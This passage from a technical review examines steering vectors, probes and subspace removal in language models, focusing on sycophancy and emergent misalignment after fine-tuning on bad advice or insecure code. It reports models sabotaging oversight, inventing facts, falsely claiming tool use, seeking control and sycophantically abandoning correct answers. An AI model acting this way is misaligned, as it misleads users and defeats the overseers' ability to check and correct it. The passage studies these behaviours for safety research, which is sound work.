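| Thoroughness | +1 | +0.5 |
| Disclosure | −0.6 | −0.3 + 0.8 = +0.5 |

The cosine is 1 × (−0.6) + 0 × 0.8 = −0.6, which suggests that each behaviour suppresses the other. Disclosure does suppress thoroughness, but not the reverse. Concluding that the two behaviours have separate or opposed mechanisms would also be wrong, because coverage raises both. A side effect depends on how one trait's steering direction affects the computation of the other trait, which the cosine between the two directions does not measure.

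Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast the side effects of steering. They trained a probe (a weighted sum of activations that predicts a behaviour's score) for each behaviour, and estimated from ordinary text how activations change between the steered layer and a later one. They used that estimate to carry each steering direction forward to the later layer and calculate how much it would change each probe's prediction. For behaviours they hadn't yet steered, the forecast had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It was at most slightly better than cosine similarity at predicting the signs of the largest effects, and that difference was within the margin of error.

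### What cosine similarity can and can't tell

Cosine similarity explained between 1 and 19 per cent of the variance in the side effects, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions reached 23 per cent, but Ong and colleagues could identify the best version for each model only after measuring the effects it was supposed to predict.

Low similarity between two steering directions is weak evidence that the traits are separate. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, built directions for five traits of an AI agent, including autonomy and eagerness to use tools. No two directions had a cosine similarity above 0.09, yet steering along each one made the model less likely to ask the user for help. Three of them also made it act more on its own, by searching the web or running code. Yap concludes that the directions produce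 the same behaviour by different routes. The evidence comes from one model and 50 scenarios, and most of the directions belong to different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found something similar within a single layer. Directions for characters such as a devil's advocate reduced sycophancy 68 to 98 per cent as much as a direction made to reduce it, although their cosines with that direction were below 0.17 in absolute value. The paper notes that the directions are geometrically distinct but may still work through the same mechanism later in the model.

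A trait also doesn't have a single correct direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) took directions for formality, politeness and sentiment and added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to each. The effect of steering barely changed, differing on average by 0.12 standard deviations in one model and 0.13 in the other. If the original direction v also has length 1, separately adding two vectors that are perpendicular to v and to each other produces two directions with a cosine of 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5. Both would steer the model in almost the same way, so a researcher could halve the cosine between two directions while barely changing what they do.

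The similarity between two traits' directions does sometimes predict whether steering one will move the other. In *PERSONA* (2026), the directions for nervousness and carelessness had a correlation of 0.60, and steering for nervousness also raised carelessness, though only 18 per cent as much as it raised nervousness. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), steering for one component of empathy reduced another in two of three models, which fits the negative similarity between their directions. A high or strongly negative cosine is a reasonable hint that steering one trait will affect the other, but it doesn't identify the mechanism, and a cosine near zero doesn't rule out a shared one.

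### The same traits under different methods

If steering revealed a fixed link between two traits, different ways of making the direction should produce much the same side effects. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested this with five methods on three models, Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered to suppress refusal, to reduce two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements) and to reduce two kinds of bias, and measured the results on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

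√(average of (score after steering − score before)²)

over the datasets outside the target. Squaring the changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out.

No steering method was best throughout, and the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target. In Llama-3.1-8B, two methods were about equally good at reducing claims that had no support in either the prompt or the training data. One, which used the difference of means from multiple-choice prompts, also increased statements that contradicted the prompt. The other, which used the main direction along which the activations varied, reduced them. If both directions had only weakened a component that produces both kinds of hallucination, both methods should have reduced both kinds, so at least one direction must have changed something else as well.

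Results also differed between models. Steering against hallucination moved political answers to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B. Suppressing refusal consistently worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy, but it affected moral judgement in some models and hardly at all in others. These side effects probably don't come from general damage to the models, because scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 per cent on average.

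In all three sizes of Qwen-2.5 that Siu and colleagues tested, social behaviours were the most sensitive to changes in refusal. That makes a real connection within this model family more plausible. They make no claim about its cause, but suggest superposition as one possibility. Under this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to overlap. Steering one would then also shift others that overlap with it, even if the model never uses them together.

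### Other explanations and their controls

Steering one trait can therefore move another in at least four ways that don't require a mechanism specific to the two. The table gives a control for each way, with flattery as the steered trait.

| Route | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| General style change | Flattering answers are longer, and longer answers score higher on many traits | Hold length and elaboration fixed, or subtract the effect common to most traits |
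| Downstream propagation | Having praised the user, the model goes on to agree with them | Give the steered and unsteered models the same opening text, or reset the flattery signal in later layers |
| Impure direction | The prompts that brought out flattery also brought out informality | Make the direction again from other prompts and by other methods |
| Damage | The model can no longer follow the question, so it stops disagreeing | Limit the dose, reverse the direction, and compare with a matched random direction |

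Style is the easiest to check, since Ong and colleagues could do it with scores they already had. An impure direction is harder to deal with. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that directions made in one setting often had quite different effects when the model wrote summaries or emails, and suggested that they may capture aspects of a trait specific to the original task. An effect that appears with directions from several tasks is less likely to come from the wording of one set of prompts.

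Researchers can also try removing the part of a trait's direction that overlaps with another trait's direction. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) did this for the five main personality traits. Making all the directions perpendicular reduced the links between traits but made steering much less effective, so the method now separates only pairs with a cosine above 0.5. The result is ambiguous because the removed part could be an artifact of the prompts or the component that the two traits share. Ong and colleagues also cite Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), who found that traits still interfere after this treatment. We would expect this if cosine similarity predicts side effects poorly.

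Steering can damage a model in ways that look like a change in character. Yap counted the model as autonomous if it never asked the user for help, so a model that did nothing got a perfect score. By this measure, the directions for persistence and risk-taking had the largest effects of all five, at 1.29 standard deviations, but neither made the model do more on its own. In Yap's best result for risk-taking, the model used no tools in 70 per cent of scenarios, compared with 38 per cent before steering.

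Automatic checks can pass damaged text. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes a heavily steered answer that technically followed its instruction but distorted the meaning, so it helps to read some of the answers. Safe steering strengths also differ between models. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), one direction reduced Llama's coherence to 40 per cent at the highest strength, while coherence stayed above 89 per cent in all the other cases.

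Siu and colleagues limited damage by rejecting any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts by a KL divergence above 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled, though the increase may partly reflect stronger steering, since the unfiltered settings were often more effective on the target too. Reversing the direction is a more specific test. Yang and colleagues noticed that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target, and that these gains disappeared or became losses when they steered the opposite way. General damage would lower the scores in both directions, so these effects depend on something the direction represents.

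Downstream propagation is the hardest of the four to exclude, because steering one layer affects every later layer and then the text itself. Yap found that steering only while the model read the prompt made it act more on its own, whereas steering only while it wrote its answer had no detectable effect. The change therefore began while the model processed the prompt, and the model carried it forward without further steering. Side effects on a second trait could arise at any point along the way. A researcher can again test for a causal chain by holding the first trait fixed, in this case by resetting its signal in a later layer, and checking whether the second trait still moves.

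## Can traits that look alike be separated inside the model?

Wichers and colleagues trained a model to agree with wrong answers while praising the user less, but further training can separate traits that the original model produced together. Other researchers have therefore looked inside finished models for a direction for each kind of sycophancy, then tested whether a direction made from one kind also detects or changes another.

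### Probes and transfer

A linear probe turns a model's activations h into a score,

s = w · h + b,

and predicts that an answer shows the trait if s is above zero. A researcher fits the weights w and the constant b to answers with known labels. The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen answer with the trait scores higher than a randomly chosen answer without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The difference-in-means directions that researchers use for steering can also serve as w.

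In a transfer test, the researcher fits a probe to one behaviour and uses it to detect another. Good transfer means that something in the activations accompanies both behaviours, but it may only reflect a shared phrase such as "you're right". Steering with the probe's direction is a stricter test, because the direction has to change what the model does. Poor transfer doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because a probe relies on whatever best separates its training examples and can miss a feature that both behaviours share.

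### Agreement with true and false claims

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues compared three behaviours: repeating a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement), repeating a user's true claim (genuine agreement), and giving the user exaggerated praise. The questions came from simple arithmetic and eight sets of factual statements.

The researchers kept only questions that the model could answer when the user offered no opinion. It had to be right in at least 40 of 50 attempts and give the right answer about 2.7 times the probability of the next best, so ignorance can't explain why it agreed with a false claim. They also varied praise independently of whether the claim was true, and included neutral remarks such as "perfectly adequate" so that the praise direction wouldn't just track certain words.

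In Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in layers 2–10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the directions partly realigned from layer 30. Detection improved as the directions separated, with AUROC rising from 0.6–0.8 in layers 5–15 to above 0.97 in layers 20–30. Praise was detectable by layer 8, and its direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the other two throughout. Four other models showed the same pattern.

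Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model represents the two kinds of agreement separately. However, a model with only one agreement feature would produce the same pattern if it also represented whether the user's claim was true. A hypothetical example is a model whose activations consist of just two numbers, one for agreement and one for whether the claim is true.

| User's claim | Model's answer | Label | Agreement | Truth of claim |
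|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Repeats the claim | Sycophantic agreement | 1 | 0 |
| True | Repeats the claim | Genuine agreement | 1 | 1 |
| False | Contradicts the claim | Correct disagreement | 0 | 0 |
| True | Contradicts the claim | Incorrect disagreement | 0 | 1 |

If each row is equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is (1, 0) minus the average of the other three rows, (1/3, 2/3), which gives (2/3, −2/3). The same calculation for genuine agreement gives (2/3, 2/3). These directions are perpendicular, and each behaviour scores highest along its own direction, even though the model has a single agreement feature. Early layers may not yet represent whether the claim is true. In that case, only the agreement number would vary there, and the two directions would be identical. The divergence between layers 10 and 25 may therefore occur because the model begins to represent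 whether the claim is true, rather than because agreement splits into two mechanisms.

### Removing a subspace

Vennemeyer and colleagues next removed one behaviour's directions from the activations and tested whether they could still detect the others. They collected a behaviour's directions from all nine datasets and found perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span them. With those vectors as the columns of a matrix U, the projection is

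h̃ = h − UUᵀh = (I − UUᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix. This subtracts the part of h that lies along each of the vectors, so nothing in the subspace remains.

Removing the subspace for sycophantic agreement reduced detection of that trait to chance, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.55. Removing the praise subspace had no effect on its detection, and removing the subspace for genuine agreement reduced it only in early layers.

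These results add little to the cosine similarities. After the removal, the score for a direction w is

h̃ · w = h · (w − UUᵀw).

If w lies inside the removed subspace, the bracket is zero and detection must fail. If w is perpendicular to the subspace, the bracket equals w and the score can't change. Subspace removal becomes a test of mechanism when the model continues from the altered activations and the researcher measures its answers. In one version of this test, Vennemeyer and colleagues removed the subspaces of two behaviours while steering for the third, and the steering still mainly changed the third behaviour.

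### Steering agreement and praise

The table gives the effects of steering without any removal, in percentage points and averaged over layers. In each cell, the first number is the change in the steered behaviour and the second is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 / 1.0 | 8.7 / 0.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 |
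| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 / 1.5 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 3.9 / 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 / 0.6 | 7.6 / 2.2 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

A single agreement mechanism could have produced the apparent double dissociation in the two agreement columns because of the starting rates. The filter on questions meant that the unsteered model already agreed with nearly all true claims and almost no false ones. The researchers steered sycophantic agreement upwards and genuine agreement downwards. Strengthening a single mechanism would raise only agreement with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already near its maximum, and weakening it would lower only agreement with true claims.

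A test on harder questions, without the filter, avoids this problem. Before steering, 49.8 per cent of Qwen3-30B's answers agreed with misinformation and 6.2 per cent agreed with true claims. Steering for sycophantic agreement lowered the first figure by 4.5 points or raised it by 2.9, depending on the sign of the steering, and changed the second by at most 0.2 points. Steering for genuine agreement raised the second figure by 2.9 points, so that figure did have room to rise. The two kinds of agreement therefore seem partly separable in this model, although the effects are small and both kinds could still pass through a common later step.

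The evidence for separating praise from agreement is stronger, because the filter allowed praise to change and the praise direction differs from the directions for both kinds of agreement in every layer. This separation is also consistent with the training result from Wichers and colleagues. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete a sentence that began "you are", so they could have missed side effects on praise in ordinary answers.

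### Facts and opinions in two models

Sycophantic agreement may itself have several forms. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compares giving way on facts with giving way on opinions. In its test conversations, a user makes a false claim or states a strong opinion, and the assistant corrects the claim or disagrees. The user then objects with one of ten stock phrases, such as "That's plain wrong." The model under test writes the next reply, either keeping to its position or giving way. For each model and each kind of conversation, the researchers kept 500 replies that held the position and 500 that gave way, matched for average length.

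They fitted probes to one kind of conversation and tested them on both, with these AUROCs:

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Facts | Opinions | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinions | Opinions | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Opinions | Facts | 0.87 | 0.70 |

Steering gave similar results. In Gemma, the opinion and fact directions had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and either one could change either kind of sycophancy by 64 to 82 percentage points. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11. The opinion direction changed sycophancy on opinions by 59 points, while the fact direction changed it by 19. Sycophancy on facts changed by 22 points with the fact direction and 11 with the opinion direction. The separation in Llama is therefore partial, since the mismatched direction, though nearly perpendicular, still had a third to a half of the matching direction's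 effect.

A shared direction doesn't make the two behaviours equally common. Among replies the judge could classify, Gemma gave way in 74 per cent of conversations about facts and 26 per cent of those about opinions. Something else in the model must affect how readily it gives way in each kind of conversation.

Some of the transfer in Gemma may come from wording. A classifier that used only the words of the replies reached an AUROC of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions, almost as good as the probes. Baez and colleagues recorded the activations after the model had finished its reply, so a probe could be detecting stock phrases for conceding that occur in both kinds of conversation. Testing whether the word-based classifier also transfers would help show whether wording explains the result. The steering results are harder to explain this way, although a direction that made Gemma open with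 "You're right" would probably also make it concede.

Although transfer was poor in Llama, a single direction could still detect both kinds. A probe fitted to a mixture of the two reached 0.92 on each. Its direction may represent a shared feature or simply the sum of two separate ones.

Treating sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions separately worked somewhat better in Llama. A single direction made from both kinds could reduce sycophancy to 11 per cent for facts and 14 per cent for opinions without spoiling too many replies. Applying the two directions with separate doses reduced it to 9 and 7 per cent. Part of this gain may come from having more combinations of doses to choose from.

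### Shared components with separate directions

Two traits can also use the same components and still have different directions. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) studied attention heads, the small units in each layer that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Pandey ranked the heads in 12 open models by how much their output changed depending on whether a user's stated belief was right or wrong. A second ranking used true and false statements with no user involved. Depending on the model, 40 to 87 per cent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, with a median of 67 per cent.

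In Gemma-2-2B, silencing the shared heads raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging whether statements were true barely changed, from 69 to 70 per cent. The heads therefore seem to help this model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, without being necessary for judging truth.

Pandey found that many of the same heads were also among the most active for agreement with opinions in five models. But what these heads added to the residual stream for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual error, with a cosine below 0.14 in absolute value. So the low similarity between facts and opinions in Llama is compatible with shared heads. Shared heads aren't enough to establish a shared mechanism, though, because silencing them had only small and inconsistent effects on agreement with opinions. Attention heads have many functions, and even unrelated tasks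 such as detecting sentiment or topic shared four to seven times as many top heads as expected by chance.

Other researchers locate sycophancy elsewhere. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that probes can detect it in the residual stream, but that steering with them works best in a few heads in the middle layers. Noël's *Belief Without Justification* attributes it to a single weight matrix outside the attention heads in 10 of 11 models. The heads and the matrix could carry out successive steps of one process, so the accounts don't necessarily conflict. But finding two traits separate at one site doesn't show that they are separate at the others.

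### Distinctions that steering doesn't respect

A probe may detect a distinction that is hard to use for controlling the model. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of 25 topics in separate conversations. The model agreed both with a user who preferred cats and with one who preferred dogs, which is better evidence of sycophancy than agreement with either alone. On factual topics, the model agreed that the Earth is round and rejected the claim that it is flat.

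Buchan used a difference-in-means direction to steer the model from agreement towards disagreement. The direction cut agreement by 89 per cent on seven topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but it also cut agreement with correct factual statements by 14 per cent. Both rates had started well above 90 per cent. When a neutral prompt replaced one that asked the model to talk like a friend, agreement with correct statements fell from 100 to 70 per cent at half the steering strength. Testing only false claims would not have revealed this side effect.

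The activations for sycophantic and factual agreement occupied largely different subspaces, whose similarity was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.32 for random splits of the same data. The steering direction overlapped almost equally with both subspaces. Buchan concludes that the two kinds of agreement could be told apart in the model's activations but not changed separately by steering.

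That is true of this direction, but it doesn't rule out control by other means. Buchan built the direction from agreement of every kind, so its construction didn't favour sycophantic agreement over factual agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues made a separate direction for each kind, and had some success in steering each separately on harder questions. Subject matter may also explain the different subspaces, since the sycophantic answers were mostly about pets, drinks and seasons, while the factual ones were about topics such as vaccines and the moon landing.

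Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, had a Gemma-2 model play characters who agree for different reasons: to keep the peace, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes of the model's activations identified the character perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a classifier that saw only the replies was right 58 per cent of the time. The characters' different prompts could account for much of this gap. The probes were still 96.7 per cent accurate when the situation alone prompted each kind of agreement, but the situations also differed in wording.

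Adding a character's directions to a neutral run recovered 98 per cent of the shift for approval-seeking, 86 per cent for peacekeeping and 40 per cent for conflict avoidance. Removing them from a run with the character had less than 7 per cent of the effect of erasing the whole layer. Jain and colleagues attribute this small effect to redundancy, and the prompt is one likely source. They removed the directions only at the last position in one layer, so later layers could read the character again from earlier words. The directions can therefore produce these forms of sycophancy without being necessary for them.

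### Checking that a direction is real

Sometimes a direction that seems to detect a trait only fits the examples a researcher started with. Activations have thousands of dimensions, so when there are few examples, some direction will separate almost any grouping of them. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B that would predict whether the model was about to abandon a correct answer after a user objected. In a pilot with 52 replies to 13 questions, their direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the examples used to find it, but only 0.53 on new questions.

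They therefore propose four checks before anyone tries to steer with a direction:

1. Hold out whole questions, because replies to the same question are too similar to count as new examples.
2. Shuffle the labels within each question and repeat the whole procedure, to see what scores meaningless labels produce.
3. Run the same procedure on a difference that certainly exists, in this case whether the prompt contains an objection.
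4. Accept the direction only if its AUROC is at least 0.70 and is more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

With more data, the best direction in Qwen scored 0.582, just above the shuffled-label threshold of 0.574 but far below 0.70. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best direction scored 0.548, below that model's threshold of 0.581. The known difference, used as a control, scored 1.000 in both models. This confirms that the procedure works, but the control is easy because the objection appears in the text, so it can't show that the procedure would find a subtle direction.

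Aamir and Bin Adil limit their conclusion to single linear directions in small models, at the last position before the reply. They didn't try steering because the directions had failed the test. Their result doesn't contradict those of Vennemeyer and Baez and their colleagues, who used larger models, evaluated their directions on held-out examples and recorded activations after the reply. Whether a model gives way may be determined only as it generates the reply.

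Passing such a test doesn't make a direction specific, either. Buchan's activations predicted agreement on held-out topics with an AUROC of 0.81, above 0.70, but the direction made from them still reduced agreement with true statements. Researchers need the validation checks to establish that a direction detects something, and they also need to test related behaviours to find out what else it changes.

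### Refusal and sycophancy

A small exploratory analysis posted on an online forum used a sparse autoencoder to look for the latents that most influence sycophancy and refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The latents for refusal peaked at layer 11 and those for sycophancy at layer 18. No latent in any layer was among the most influential for both behaviours.

The lack of overlap between the refusal and sycophancy latents is weak evidence that the two behaviours have separate mechanisms. Each list had at most nine latents per layer, so even related behaviours might not overlap. The comparison also couldn't detect whether a refusal latent in layer 11 affects a sycophancy latent in layer 18. Such a link is plausible, because Siu and colleagues found that suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse. The experiment also applied an autoencoder trained on the base model to the chat model, which made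 the autoencoder's task harder. The main sycophancy latent responded to mathematical notation as well as sycophancy. Steering the latents for each behaviour and measuring the other would be a more direct test, and the author plans to do this for sycophancy.

### Why a separation may not carry over

A successful dissociation shows that each trait has some mechanism of its own, at least in the tested model and with the activations, prompts and measures used. The two traits may still share other mechanisms. An experiment that separates praise from agreement doesn't show that praise is separate from deception or power-seeking, which it didn't measure.

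Two models may organise the same traits differently, as Gemma and Llama seem to do with facts and opinions. Pandey's sycophancy probes also detected false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Models can also respond differently to the same test. In the experiments by Aamir and Bin Adil, Qwen abandoned correct answers for wrong ones 50 per cent of the time when the user asked whether it was sure, and 38 per cent of the time when the user was upset. Llama did so 38 per cent of the time when asked whether it was sure, and 52 per cent when the user was upset. A direction derived from one type of objection may therefore capture the stronger trigger for sycophancy in one model and the weaker trigger in another.

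Steering may be too weak in a second model to test whether two traits are separate. Buchan's method reduced sycophantic agreement in Mistral-7B only from 96 to 85 per cent, too small an effect to judge whether it was specific to that trait. The separation of praise from agreement is better supported, since Vennemeyer and colleagues found it in models from two families, but a developer would still need to repeat the steering test in any new model before relying on it.

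## Is emergent misalignment one mechanism or several?

Since 2025, several groups have argued that one internal structure produces emergent misalignment, the wide range of misbehaviour that follows training on insecure code or bad advice. This is probably the most heavily tested claim that AI traits share a cause. In contrast, researchers who look inside models for sycophancy have mostly tried to separate it into distinct parts.

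The claim that emergent misalignment has one mechanism can be about one model or several. Within one model, it would mean that threats, illegal suggestions and wishes for power all depend on the same component. Across models, it would mean that training on bad medical advice and training on insecure code cause misalignment by strengthening the same components. Either can be true without the other. For example, every bad dataset might strengthen the same five components, each of which produces a different kind of misbehaviour. Most experiments compare models trained on different data and count all misbehaviour as a single rate, so they provide more evidence about whether datasets act through the same components than about whether different misbehaviours depend on the same one.

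### One direction for many models

Much of this research uses three datasets from Turner and colleagues (2025), which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, worked with similar models. They computed a direction by averaging a misaligned model's activations over its misaligned answers and subtracting the average over its aligned ones. As Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) summarise the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, adding this direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, say that directions from models trained on different datasets had cosine similarities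 mostly above 0.8, but they doubt that this holds in general.

The transfer between models is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the similarity is. If removing a direction taken from one model reduces misalignment in another, the direction must overlap with something that helps cause the second model's misalignment.

Soligo and colleagues also used the same method to find separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment. They fine-tuned their models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. In a broadly misaligned model with several of these additions, different ones seemed to specialise in different kinds of misbehaviour.

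### Toxic and sarcastic personas

Wang and colleagues, at OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on 6,000 requests in each of eight fields, from health to car maintenance. They trained separate copies on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers, and others on secure or insecure code. On a 44-question test, every dataset of wrong answers or insecure code made the model misaligned, and none of the other datasets did.

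They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to find out what had changed. They kept the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most after bad training, steered with each, and selected the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. Its activation rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one.

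Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training. Imitating a character who gives bad advice makes the bad training answers more probable, so fine-tuning on those answers strengthens the imitation, including the character's other habits. This would explain why some OpenAI reasoning models rewarded for wrong answers mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

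But several of the other nine latents concerned sarcasm or satire, and they had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations without increasing factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire could increase them. Datasets of obviously wrong advice tended to activate the latents for satire and for sarcasm in fiction, while datasets of subtly wrong advice tended to activate one for understatement. Models trained on obviously wrong advice were also more likely to give absurd answers.

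Models trained on insecure code differed most from the others, both in the latents and in behaviour. They were less misaligned overall but more likely to mention a desire for control, whereas models trained on wrong advice more often gave users harmful advice. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how they generated the code data.

GPT-4o models that had learned to cheat on programming tests scored zero on the main misalignment test, but they more often sabotaged oversight, invented facts and claimed to have used tools they didn't have. Steering the original model with the toxic persona latent made it sabotage oversight and invent facts more often, but didn't increase false claims about tool use. A separate latent, for characters who lie, increased all three behaviours.

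These results fit a group of related components better than a single one. Finding ten latents is weak evidence for this, though, because an autoencoder can split one broad feature among several latents, and these ten resembled each other more than random latents do. Wang and colleagues could also have missed latents that affect only one kind of misbehaviour, because they chose latents for their effect on one overall score.

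Models may also be able to learn more than one character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* describes models fine-tuned on answers about a single subject, such as health, written in an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. Each model showed its character on other subjects too. This generalisation is less extreme than going from insecure code to threats, because the training data displayed the character openly, but it shows that broad misbehaviour after narrow training can take several forms.

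### A subspace found before any bad training

Subtracting a direction can push a model past neutral towards the opposite character, so a misaligned model may behave better even if its misbehaviour never depended on that direction. A direction found in an already misaligned model may also be a by-product of the misalignment instead of its cause. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoids both problems by finding a subspace in the original model and removing it by projection instead of subtraction.

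Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write ordinary answers about medicine, finance, sport and code. The model then read each answer twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as reckless and harmful and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. The words of the answer were identical both times, so the difference in activations reflects what the model had read about the writer. For each subject, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference, and measured how much the subspaces for two subjects overlapped:

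overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4,

where the θs are the angles between the subspaces' best-matching directions. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The overlap between the persona subspaces averaged 0.513, 657 times the value for random subspaces. But random subspaces are an easy baseline to beat, and subspaces Nadaf made the same way for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.801. A more useful finding is that about 82 per cent of the shared persona subspace lies outside the shared style subspace, so the two are largely distinct.

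The experiments tested a version of the persona subspace with up to four directions in each of three layers. Nadaf fixed this version before fine-tuning any model. An answer counted as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

| What Nadaf did | Misaligned answers | With a random subspace or direction | With no intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
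| Removed the subspace from activations throughout training on risky financial advice | 0.0% | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Removed it from the activations of an already misaligned model | 17.7% | 28.2% | 27.9% |
| Kept weight updates from moving along it during training | 26.6% | (not run) | 26.7% |
| Added its leading direction to the original model, with no training | up to 45.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first row is based on 2,100 answers from three training runs. None of the answers was misaligned in any of the 83 groups of test questions, although the ordinary fine-tuned model had misbehaved on 58. If separate mechanisms had produced different kinds of misbehaviour, we might expect some to survive. The result held for training on extreme sports, where misalignment fell from 25.9 per cent to zero. It also held when Nadaf trained for twice as long, by which point misalignment had begun to return in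 Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments.

When Nadaf added the direction to the original model, the rate of misaligned answers rose with the amount added. At 15, 20, 25 and 30 per cent of the activations' typical length, the rates were 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent, and at least 98 per cent of the answers were coherent. At 50 per cent, fewer than one answer in 20 was coherent. It is not very surprising that the direction can cause misalignment, since Nadaf made it from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer. The finding that removing the subspace during training prevents misalignment is more informative, because it shows something about how ordinary fine-tuning produces misalignment.

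Nadaf interprets the subspace as representing the kind of author the model is imitating. On this view, skilfully bad answers are evidence of a bad author, and because the model uses the same representation of the author on every subject, a change learned from financial advice appears on other subjects as well. This would also explain the result of the insecure-code control. The rival explanation is that training changes directions that help with the narrow task, and some of those directions happen to affect other behaviour.

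### Forming misalignment and expressing it

Removing the subspace during training eliminated misalignment, but removing it after training reduced misalignment by only 36 per cent (95 per cent interval: 17 to 52). Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for misalignment to form but accounts for only about a third of its expression.

In the first experiment, the model couldn't use the subspace while it was learning. Nadaf then lifted the restriction and tested the model normally, so the result reflects what training had changed in the weights. In the second, the model had already learned to produce misalignment, and the projection acted only while it wrote its answers. By then, training may have given the model other ways to produce the same behaviour. Alternatively, the projection may be less effective when applied after training. Nadaf's data can't distinguish these explanations.

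When testing whether two traits share a mechanism, it matters whether the subspace is removed during or after training. Removal after training had only a modest effect, so a researcher who tried nothing else might have concluded that most of the misbehaviour came from elsewhere. With only the results of removal during training, the same researcher might have concluded that the subspace explained all of the finished model's misbehaviour.

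The result also depends on where the researcher intervenes. Preventing some of the weights from changing along the subspace during training made almost no difference in Nadaf's experiments. Editing the weights afterwards didn't work either. After one such edit, the same small amount of the persona direction was enough to start moving the model towards misaligned answers again. When Nadaf re-extracted the persona subspace, about 97 per cent of it lay within the space that the edit was supposed to have cleared. Nadaf thinks the model expresses misalignment through these activations, while training writes it into the weights in a form that these edits don't isolate.

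Nadaf describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt (2026) in which steering a smaller model away from a persona direction by subtracting it throughout training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent, with only one training run per condition. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. Misalignment fell when they instead removed the direction by projection in models of two other sizes.

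### What else the projection removed

Nadaf had required that the rate at which the model gave risky financial advice change by no more than 5 percentage points, but it fell from 90.2 per cent to zero. The projection therefore didn't separate broad misalignment from the narrow training task. Reckless financial advice may itself be an expression of the bad character, so that blocking the character also blocks the advice. Or the projection may have stopped the model from representing any unusual character, or from learning much from this dataset.

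The measurements can't distinguish between these possibilities. Broad misalignment and the narrow habit were measured with the same alignment score, so anything that made all answers better behaved would have lowered both. A model fine-tuned on a harmless task still performed it perfectly under the same projection, but that task required only well-behaved answers. The results from Ustaomeroglu and Qu and the narrow-solution experiments do suggest that the habit can occur without broad misalignment.

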